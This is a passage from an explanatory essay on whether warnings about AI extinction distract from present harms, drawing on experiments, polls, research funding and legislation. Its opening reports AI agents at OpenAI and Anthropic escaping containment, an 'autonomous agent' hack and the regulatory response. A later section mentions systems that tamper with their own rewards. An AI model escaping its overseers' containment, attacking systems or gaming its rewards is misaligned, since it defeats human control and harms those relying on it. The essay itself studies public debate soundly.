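People kept asking about OpenAI's conduct after the hack, so agentive framing does not work as well as critics fear. TechCrunch published an article on how OpenAI's "human mistake" had led to the hack, and the blog post *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* blamed both OpenAI's missing protections and Hugging Face's vulnerable database. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the hack an "autonomous agent" attack. Even so, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences. In August the attorneys general of 15 American states wrote to OpenAI demanding more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

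Those were requests for money and information, and nobody had yet punished the company. The European Commission may go further. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed escapes by their agents. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked the two companies how they test and contain their models. Since August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

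Talk of rogue agents has not deterred the Commission from preparing investigations into the companies. The companies could still escape if the Act's research exemption covers tests on unreleased models, as some lawyers argue. But if the Commission dropped the investigations for that reason, this would be little evidence about the effect of agentive framing, because the companies would have escaped through an exemption written by legislators. The critics would have much better evidence if the companies argued that nobody could have foreseen what the agents did, and the Commission accepted that argument.

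That argument would be difficult to make, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act. The code requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce four kinds of risk, including help with attacks on computer systems and loss of control over the AI.

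## Whether talk of extinction lowers public concern about present harms

Many critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, complained that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention. The same month the journal Nature ran an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. These are claims about cause and effect, which researchers can test, but the first large experiment did not appear until April 2025.

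### The argument in steps

Swoboda and colleagues turned the complaint into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

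They found little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI soared, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They also doubt that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. For example, when Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. They concede that talk of extinction could distract somewhat. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, so he has a stake in the answer.

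Their version leaves out the idea that makes the complaint plausible to most people, which is that attention is scarce. Richards and colleagues did include it. They wrote that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. On that basis the argument goes like this:

1. People can attend to only so many problems at once.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of their attention.
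3. It takes that attention from the present harms of AI.
4. So people are less concerned about present harms than they would otherwise be.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The third is much less certain, because someone who spends an hour reading about Coxon might otherwise have spent it reading about deepfakes, reading about climate change or watching football. The conclusion is also about concern rather than attention, and people can stop reading about a problem without worrying less about it.

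### Competition for the front page

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988) that problems compete for space in public arenas such as newspapers, courts and legislatures, each of which can deal with only a limited number at once. A front page, for example, has room for only a few stories. Dramatic problems have an advantage, and a problem that succeeds in one arena often spreads because people who work in other arenas are watching. The communication scholar Jian-Hua Zhu proposed a zero-sum theory in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), in which one issue rises on the public agenda only at the expense of others.

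Natural disasters provide good evidence for this kind of competition. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 of them for *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007). They found that the American government was less likely to send help when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Games do not make an earthquake any less deadly, so they probably reduced aid by pushing the disaster out of the news.

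Extinction is a dramatic subject, so it should do well in this competition. But extinction and deepfakes are both stories about AI, whereas the Olympics and an earthquake are unrelated. An editor who becomes interested in AI because of the extinction warnings may hire a reporter who also writes about deepfakes. Coverage of AI's various dangers can therefore grow together, at the expense of other subjects, even if the total space for news is fixed.

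### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber developed a similar idea about emotions in the 1990s. According to her "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they become more worried about one threat, they become less worried about others. The hypothesis seemed to fit the 2008 recession, when concern about climate change fell as people worried about money.

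The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harder test. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) compared the answers of 1,858 people in Britain who took the same survey in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four questions about how serious climate change is, the answers did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to the respondent's own family, the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% still thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world than COVID-19, while 33% thought the opposite.

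People did talk less about climate change. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found much the same in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The researchers concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but found only limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. Weber, who co-wrote this study, had no obvious reason to want the hypothesis to fail, and neither did Lorraine Whitmarsh, who co-wrote the British study and whose work on the recession had supported the hypothesis.

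Some results support the idea that worry about one threat reduces worry about another. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* found that people considered air pollution less dangerous to their health during the pandemic than before it. However, the two surveys had different participants, and the first was conducted face to face and the second online. A review, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, calls the evidence mixed and mentions research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

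Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. That would limit how far their result applies to AI. People have had decades to form a view on climate change but only a few years to form one on deepfakes, and a newer worry might be easier to displace.

### When one fear feeds another

Fear of extinction could also make people more worried about present harms. In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a newspaper-style account of one person's death and then estimate how many people die from various causes. Those who had read a sad story gave higher estimates even for causes unrelated to it, seemingly because their bad mood affected all their estimates.

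*Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* found that people who were more emotionally affected by the pandemic also saw climate change as more of a risk, which fits this account. But some people may worry more about risks in general, which would produce the same pattern.

With AI, worry about extinction can also spread to present harms for a more rational reason. Someone who learns that a company cannot control its most advanced system may reasonably wonder whether the same company has checked its hiring software for bias. Warnings about carelessness or a lack of understanding are the most likely to raise such doubts. Warnings that make the technology sound almost infallible, which critics such as Gebru complain about, are less likely to do so, because a person who believes that AI is nearly all-knowing might trust its decisions more.

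### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

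The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening texts in the manner of the New York Times.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. The researchers later realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how much it would matter, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how big its impact would be. The third experiment included all three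 measures.

The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale. The p-value is the probability of measuring an effect at least that large if the headlines actually had none. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses, which makes some impressive results likely by chance. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
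|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
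| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, so they had clearly absorbed the message. Six of the seven effects on concern about present harms were increases, although only one was statistically clear. This gives slight support to the idea that worry about extinction increases worry about present harms, and almost none to the claim that it distracts from them.

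The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the rated impact of present harms, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Critics would predict such a result, since biased hiring software may seem a smaller matter to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The fall did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the published figures imply that the true effect was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. But the difference between the two experiments may not be entirely due to chance. Half of the participants in the second were British, and every participant in it rated only one statement of each kind, whereas those in the third rated all of them.

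Even people who had just read about extinction thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, and more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally. The difference in likelihood is unsurprising, because biased decisions already happen. The equal impact ratings are more surprising, and suggest either that people take present harms very seriously or that a ten-point scale can't capture how much worse extinction would be than a biased decision.

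### What the experiments leave open

Participants read five headlines in one sitting and answered questions soon afterwards. People who follow the news have seen such headlines for years, and the effects might build up or wear off with repetition. The experiments also took place more than two years before September 2026, when the risk of extinction from AI was the top story on cable news.

A more serious limitation is that the questionnaire itself mentioned present harms, so anyone who had forgotten about deepfakes while reading about extinction was reminded of them. Newspaper readers outside an experiment get no such reminder. Participants could also give every danger a high rating, so they never had to choose between them. The experiments therefore tested worry much better than they tested attention, and attention seemed to be scarce during the pandemic.

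The control group is also not quite the right comparison when an editor prints a story about extinction in place of one about deepfakes, because readers then miss the story about deepfakes. To measure that loss, researchers would compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so anyone can make this comparison.

The experiments also did not involve editors or legislators. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the result is evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim for individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes likewise said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce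 alertness to present problems.

Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic who thinks governments should ignore published estimates of extinction risk, praised the study and wrote that he had been wrong to think talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. He said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He doesn't think the distraction claim has held up for public policy either. He sees many examples since 2023 of people focused on extinction and people focused on present harms benefiting from each other, although the two groups are generally unwilling to work together.

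### What people read and searched for

Existential risks take up little of the news about AI, which suggests that they haven't pushed present harms out of it. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined which negative effects of AI the media covered in six regions. In North America, existential risks appeared in 6.7% of the coverage, compared with 50.9% for societal risks and 32.9% for risks to legal and other rights. The highest share for existential risks in any region was 9%, in Europe and the Middle East.

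These figures put a rough limit on how much coverage present harms could have lost. If North American editors had replaced every article that mentioned existential risk with one about present harms, present harms would have gained about seven articles in every hundred. The true loss was probably smaller, because the percentages add up to more than 100, so some articles must have covered several kinds of risk. But the figures are from before September 2026, and they count a front-page story the same as a short item that few people read.

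Journalists may pay more attention to some present harms than researchers do. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news articles with the academic papers in a large database of AI risks. Misuse by malicious people ranked second in the news and third in the papers, and misinformation was also more prominent in the news.

The tone of the coverage did change after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that language about warnings became much more common, and that journalists more often mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining which ones they meant. This suggests that alarm could harm the critics' cause in a subtler way, by leaving readers with a vague sense that AI is dangerous but no idea what to demand from a company or a politician. A reader who knows about sexual deepfakes, by contrast, can ask for a law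 against them.

Swoboda and colleagues also cite an analysis of Google searches from 2023. That spring, the open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction caused a burst of interest in existential risk. Searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright were higher after the burst began than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the open letter, although searches for autonomous weapons were lower. Several well-known critics, including Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan, also gained Twitter followers unusually quickly around this time, presumably because people reporting on the warnings wanted someone to argue against them.

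The analyst also used a statistical model to estimate how interest in extinction affected searches about present harms, after allowing for interest in AI generally. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches about AI ethics by 0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates are reliable only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely. The analyst, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the risk advocates, called the evidence weak. Still, the evidence makes a dramatic collapse of interest in present harms hard to believe.

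### What people told pollsters

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans about both kinds of danger several times. The first two columns come from YouGov (2025), and the third from YouGov (2026).

| Concern about AI | March 2025 | June 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that it will end the human race | 37% | 43% | 45% |
| Very concerned about deepfakes | 58% | 63% | 63% |
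| Very concerned about dependence on technology | 45% | 50% | 49% |
| Very concerned about loss of creativity and drive | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| Very concerned about less face-to-face contact | 41% | 46% | 47% |

Between March and June 2025, fear of extinction rose by six points and each of the other worries by five. All of them then stayed about the same until the following April. Each poll had a margin of error of about four points, so no single change means much, but the worries did not move in opposite directions. Familiar dangers also continued to worry far more people than extinction did. In April 2026, 52% were very concerned about state surveillance and 37% about the reinforcement of social biases, compared with 18% about the end of the human race.

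Worry about jobs grew as well. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Gallup (2026) found a rise from 73% to 79% in a year, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a rise from 56% to 70% in slightly less time. These answers are forecasts, so they don't show how concerned people are about workers AI has already harmed.

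Pew's longer series covers the period of the first big wave of extinction warnings. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI was 38% in December 2022, 52% in early August 2023, and 52% again in June 2026. ChatGPT and the warnings both reached the public around the time concern rose, so the poll cannot separate their effects.

People's answers depend heavily on how pollsters ask. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. Differences in wording also make it hard to say how much the warnings of September 2026 changed people's minds. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten" human survival. This is hard to compare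 with YouGov's 45% in April, because YouGov used the much stronger wording that AI "will cause the end of the human race".

The Quinnipiac poll is still the most useful one for the distraction claim, because it followed three weeks of intense coverage of rogue AI agents. In that poll, 53% of respondents thought that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, almost the same as in March. The pollsters also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Unlike the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, this question made people choose between two concerns, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose the agents. Some of those who chose humans, though, may have been thinking of terrorists with biological weapons and not of any present harm.

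Worry may also direct people's attention less than either side assumes. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not name AI. In early summer 2026, then, neither extinction nor the present harms of AI were a high priority for most voters, and the present harms probably competed for attention more with issues such as the cost of living than with talk of superintelligence.

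### The missing comparison

Searches, news stories and worries about present harms mostly grew or held steady while talk of extinction spread. This rules out the crudest version of the distraction claim, that present harms disappear from view. But attention to present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction, so that talk could still have crowded them out.

Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 stories about AI in 2022, 60 of them about present harms. In 2023 it publishes 300, with 150 about present harms and 50 about extinction. Coverage of present harms has more than doubled, but the effect of the extinction warnings depends on what the newspaper would have published without them. If it would still have published 300 stories about AI, with the same proportion on present harms as in 2022, 180 would have been about present harms, so the warnings reduced that coverage by 30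 stories. But the warnings may have made the editor take AI seriously. If the newspaper would otherwise have published only 200 stories about AI, 120 of them about present harms, the warnings increased that coverage by 30. Counting the published stories can't show which is true, because they are the same in both cases.

Researchers need a case in which talk of extinction increased for some people and not for others, and American politics may provide a rough one. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals' concern about deepfakes and biased decisions should have fallen relative to conservatives' over that period if fear of extinction displaces other worries, and risen if it increases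 them. Other things also changed for the two groups, including which party held the presidency, so the comparison would be suggestive at best.

An experiment on the news itself would be better, because it wouldn't ask people questions that remind them of harms they might have forgotten. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to let them choose at random when to publish stories on particular subjects. Public discussion of those subjects on social media rose noticeably afterwards. Researchers could do the same with stories about extinction and see whether people then posted less about deepfakes, surveillance and biased decisions.

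## Whether research, money and laws were diverted

A person can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but institutions have to choose which grants to fund and which bills to debate. If talk of extinction takes anything away from work on present harms, the loss should be easiest to find in those choices.

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Emily Bender said she was concerned that people could use the money flooding into AI to influence officials and steer debates about regulation towards hypothetical dangers (KIRO 7, *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage*, 2026). She wanted regulators to attend to "the real harms", including harms to workers, the environment, education and healthcare. She and Alex Hanna made a similar case in 2023 in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, citing wrongful arrests,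 surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography.

Bender's worry was about what could happen, and it can now be compared with more than three years of decisions. As with news coverage, the question is whether present harms received less research, funding and legislation than they would have otherwise.

### Two research communities

If fear of extinction had diverted research, some researchers who published on bias or privacy would have switched to superintelligence, slowing the growth of work on present harms.

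For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI's social effects from 2020 to 2025. They looked for 114 keywords typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 used only safety keywords, 2,959 used only ethics keywords and 609 used both.

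Ethics was therefore about as large a field as safety, although equal totals could hide a shift from year to year. The two fields together made up only 6% of all the papers. If every pure safety paper had been an ethics paper instead, the ethics share would have risen from 2.9% to 5.7%. Both fields probably lose far more researchers to ordinary work on making AI more capable than to each other.

The two communities rarely work together. About 83% of collaborations were between people from the same community, compared with about half if people in two groups of this size had paired at random. Some of the other evidence for a split is weaker. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields, and concluded that contact depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random,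 the figure was still 86%, so almost any network of this shape would appear to depend on a few people. Also, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

Two groups that never write papers together may still compete for the same students and jobs, or they may draw on entirely different people, so their separation doesn't show that one diverted people from the other. Researchers could test for diversion by checking whether authors who began in ethics moved to safety after the warnings of 2023.

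Few of the safety papers reviewed in *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) dealt with superintelligence and extinction. The review covered 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers collected by November 2023 and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as image classifiers that fail when a picture is corrupted. The smallest group, which included those few papers, dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as systems that tamper with their own rewards.

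Their method favours this result, because they searched for the word "robust", which engineers use constantly, and left out most preprints and all forum posts, where much of the writing on superintelligence appears. Still, counting every safety paper as a paper about extinction would greatly exaggerate the diversion, since a method that makes a classifier more reliable can also prevent a wrong diagnosis or a wrongful arrest.

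### What researchers worry about

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that 4,260 AI researchers completed in summer 2024. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. The most common concern was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Bias accounted for 4.5%.

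The 3.4% figure is a little low as a measure of the worry that risk advocates express, because the team put closely related answers in other categories. Alignment and control had 4.0%, advanced AI 2.0%, unspecified fears about safety 1.6% and human disempowerment 1.0%. The five categories together account for at most 12%, since one answer could count in up to three categories.

A question about people's single greatest worry also doesn't measure their other worries. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise that survey for treating researchers as people who can predict the future. But the two results are compatible, because someone can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about existing scams.

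The London survey makes it hard to argue that extinction had come to dominate researchers' priorities by 2024. But only 7.6% of the people invited responded, and most of those worked at universities, not at the companies that build the largest models. Respondents also reported what worried them, which may differ from what they are paid to study.

### Who gets the money

Philanthropists give much more to work labelled AI safety than to any comparable joint effort on present harms. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, updated on 1 November 2026, gives these estimates for some of the largest funders:

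| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |

The bulletin's figures for 2025 total roughly $570 million, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. The figures for 2026 are less comparable because Coefficient Giving's billion dollars is for catastrophic risks of every kind, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers AI's effects on young people.

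The main comparison on the other side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations including Ford and MacArthur. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) announced its launch on 14 October 2025. The coalition promised $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists its priorities as democracy, education, culture, labour and security. The security priority includes driverless cars and automated decisions about credit. According to Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund*, the first grants, in May 2026, totalled a little over $18 million.

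On these figures, safety funders gave more than five times as much in 2025 as Humanity AI plans to give in an average year. The true gap is probably smaller, because civil rights groups, trade unions, newsrooms and universities also work on present harms, and no one has added up their budgets. But the critics are right that more money is dedicated to AI safety than to present harms.

That doesn't show how much of the money would otherwise have gone to reducing present harms. The loss from a grant is its size multiplied by the share the funder would have spent on that work instead. For the $570 million, the loss would be about $11 million if that share was 2% and $228 million if it was 40%.

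Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, grew out of a partnership with GiveWell, which looks for charities that save the most lives per dollar. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. If its staff stopped believing that AI could cause extinction, they would more likely spend that money on malaria nets or preventing pandemics than on audits of hiring software. So if fear of superintelligence has diverted its money, global health is the first place to look for a loss. Even there a loss isn't obvious, since Manifund reports that the Against Malaria Foundation received its largest grant ever from Coefficient Giving in August 2026.

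Ford and MacArthur are a better test of diversion, because they have long funded work on justice and civil rights and could have cut it to pay for research on superintelligence. Instead, they helped to launch Humanity AI more than two years after the first big wave of warnings. Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* lists the AI Now Institute and Gebru's institute, DAIR, among the groups that received $500,000 each. The foundations might have spent some of Humanity AI's $500 million on similar projects anyway, so the new funding may amount to less than that.

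Governments have funded research on both present harms and advanced AI. In 2023 America's National Science Foundation gave $20 million to an institute on trustworthy AI in law and society, and also set up a $20 million programme, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, on the safety of learning systems. Britain has focused more on advanced AI. Its AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million that includes money from companies and foundations. Earlier, in 2024, the government offered £8.5 million for research on protecting society from dangers such as deepfakes and cyberattacks.

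Funders can also divert attention by paying for people who work in government. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding an organisation that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Congressional offices are small and few of their staff know much about AI, so one fellow can strongly influence which problems a senator hears about. These placements are better evidence for the critics than the size of any grant, though they don't show that a fellow caused a bill on present harms to fail.

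### Britain's summit and its institute

The summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is probably the clearest case of an institution putting the risk of extinction ahead of present harms. It concentrated on two dangers from the most advanced AI, misuse and loss of control. In an open letter, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and human rights groups, called it "a missed opportunity" and complained that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They had a good point, because a two-day meeting with a short guest list has very little room for other topics and people.

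But the summit might not have happened without the fear of extinction, and its results were broader than its agenda. The governments at Bletchley commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by Yoshua Bengio. It has sections on bias, fake content, jobs, privacy and the environment, so Roytburg and Miller are too harsh when they say that such reports have largely neglected bias and fairness.

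If international diplomacy on AI was focused on extinction in 2023, that focus did not last. The Paris summit in February 2025 gave much more time to jobs, culture and the public interest, as later summits moved away from catastrophe, and this time it was Dario Amodei who called the summit a missed opportunity.

A few days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government had created the institute because of catastrophic risk, and it was now explicitly dropping a present harm from the institute's work. But the new priorities did include some present harms, and the institute set up a team with the Home Office to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

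Fear of extinction probably did not cause the change. The British government was courting AI companies and wanted economic growth, and Britain and the United States had both just refused to sign the Paris declaration. The American government went further. Wired reported in March 2025 that new instructions for researchers working with the US AI Safety Institute had removed references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". If concern about safety had been displacing concern about fairness, the instructions would likely have kept the references to safety.

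### What legislators did

Legislators have limited time, so discussing extinction could delay laws on present harms by taking up some of that time. In autumn 2023, soon after the first wave of warnings, Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, held nine closed forums on AI. Only one was about alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Others covered work, elections, privacy, copyright and the use of AI in areas such as healthcare and housing.

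Laws are easier to count than hours spent. The table covers some of the most prominent measures of 2024 and 2025.

| Measure | Main subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Both kinds of risk | Passed |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 | Biased automated decisions | Passed, then postponed |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Catastrophes | Vetoed |
| US Take It Down Act, 2025 | Sexual images shared without consent, including deepfakes | Passed |
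| California's SB 53, 2025 | Catastrophes | Passed |
| California's SB 243, 2025 | Chatbots that act as companions | Passed |
| California's SB 7, 2025 | AI that disciplines or dismisses workers | Vetoed |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Catastrophes | Passed, after the governor had it amended |

California is the best test, because its legislature dealt with both kinds of risk at once. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, his office pointed out that he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days. Most dealt with present problems such as sexual deepfakes, false election material and actors' control over digital copies of themselves. The fight over SB 1047 got most of the headlines that summer, but these bills still became law.

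State lawmakers have paid particular attention to deepfakes. According to Ballotpedia, 47 American states had passed some kind of law against them by mid-2025. At the end of that year, only California and New York had major laws on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models. These counts are weak evidence of how much the laws achieve, since a state can ban deceptive election videos and never prosecute anyone.

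Laws on automated decisions have had much less success. Colorado passed the first broad American law against bias in automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing, but then postponed its start. California's legislature has repeatedly failed to pass a similar one. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of adults without consent, but relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions.

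This difference is a problem for the distraction claim. Talk of extinction should draw legislators away from both deepfakes and biased decisions, but only action on biased decisions has stalled. Lobbying is a likelier explanation. Employers, banks, insurers and landlords all use automated decisions and can lobby against rules that would cost them money, while people who make sexual deepfakes of strangers have no trade association to lobby for them.

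Critics could answer that deepfakes are vivid enough to compete with extinction for attention, while bias in hiring is hard to see and is neglected. That may be part of the explanation, but opponents of the Colorado law mainly objected to its cost and complexity, rather than arguing that legislators should be working on superintelligence.

The EU AI Act shows how lawmakers can address a new kind of risk alongside an existing one. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, to regulate AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Legislators later added duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models but kept the original rules on risky uses. The final Act also bans social scoring and, with a few exceptions, the use of AI to infer emotions at work.

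The timetable supports the critics' case better. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Three months later, the Commission proposed delaying many of the rules on hiring, credit and similar uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Critics could reasonably cite this as a case of present harms losing out to advanced AI, but the Commission said it proposed the delay because technical standards weren't ready and businesses needed simpler rules.

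### Lobbying and deregulation

Bender's argument starts with money, and AI companies do spend heavily on politics. The campaign group Public Citizen counted about 3,400 people lobbying the American government on AI in 2023, more than twice as many as the year before. But most of the industry's political money has not gone to supporting rules about hypothetical dangers. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, which is mainly about catastrophes.

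On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. This fits Bender's description better, because an AI company was paying to influence which politicians would write the rules. Her argument would need evidence that those politicians then neglected present harms, and some safeguards the group supports, such as protections for children, address present harms.

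Deregulation has hurt both causes. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests and told agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms in areas such as housing. President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office. The proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws would have blocked rules on both bias and catastrophes, and campaigners from both camps opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

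In December 2025 Trump signed another order, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He singled out Colorado's law, arguing that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false answers. That month the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, cancelled its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. The commission said the order burdened innovation. These officials knew about the present harms but disagreed that the government should regulate them in this way.

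### After September 2026

The record before September 2026 gives Bender's claim little support, but the events of that month may have changed what legislators do. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) said that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" policy conversations about AI, and that this seemed to happen at least once a year. A bill often takes more than a year, so a month is short for a legislature, and earlier bursts of alarm could dominate the conversation and still leave time for other laws.

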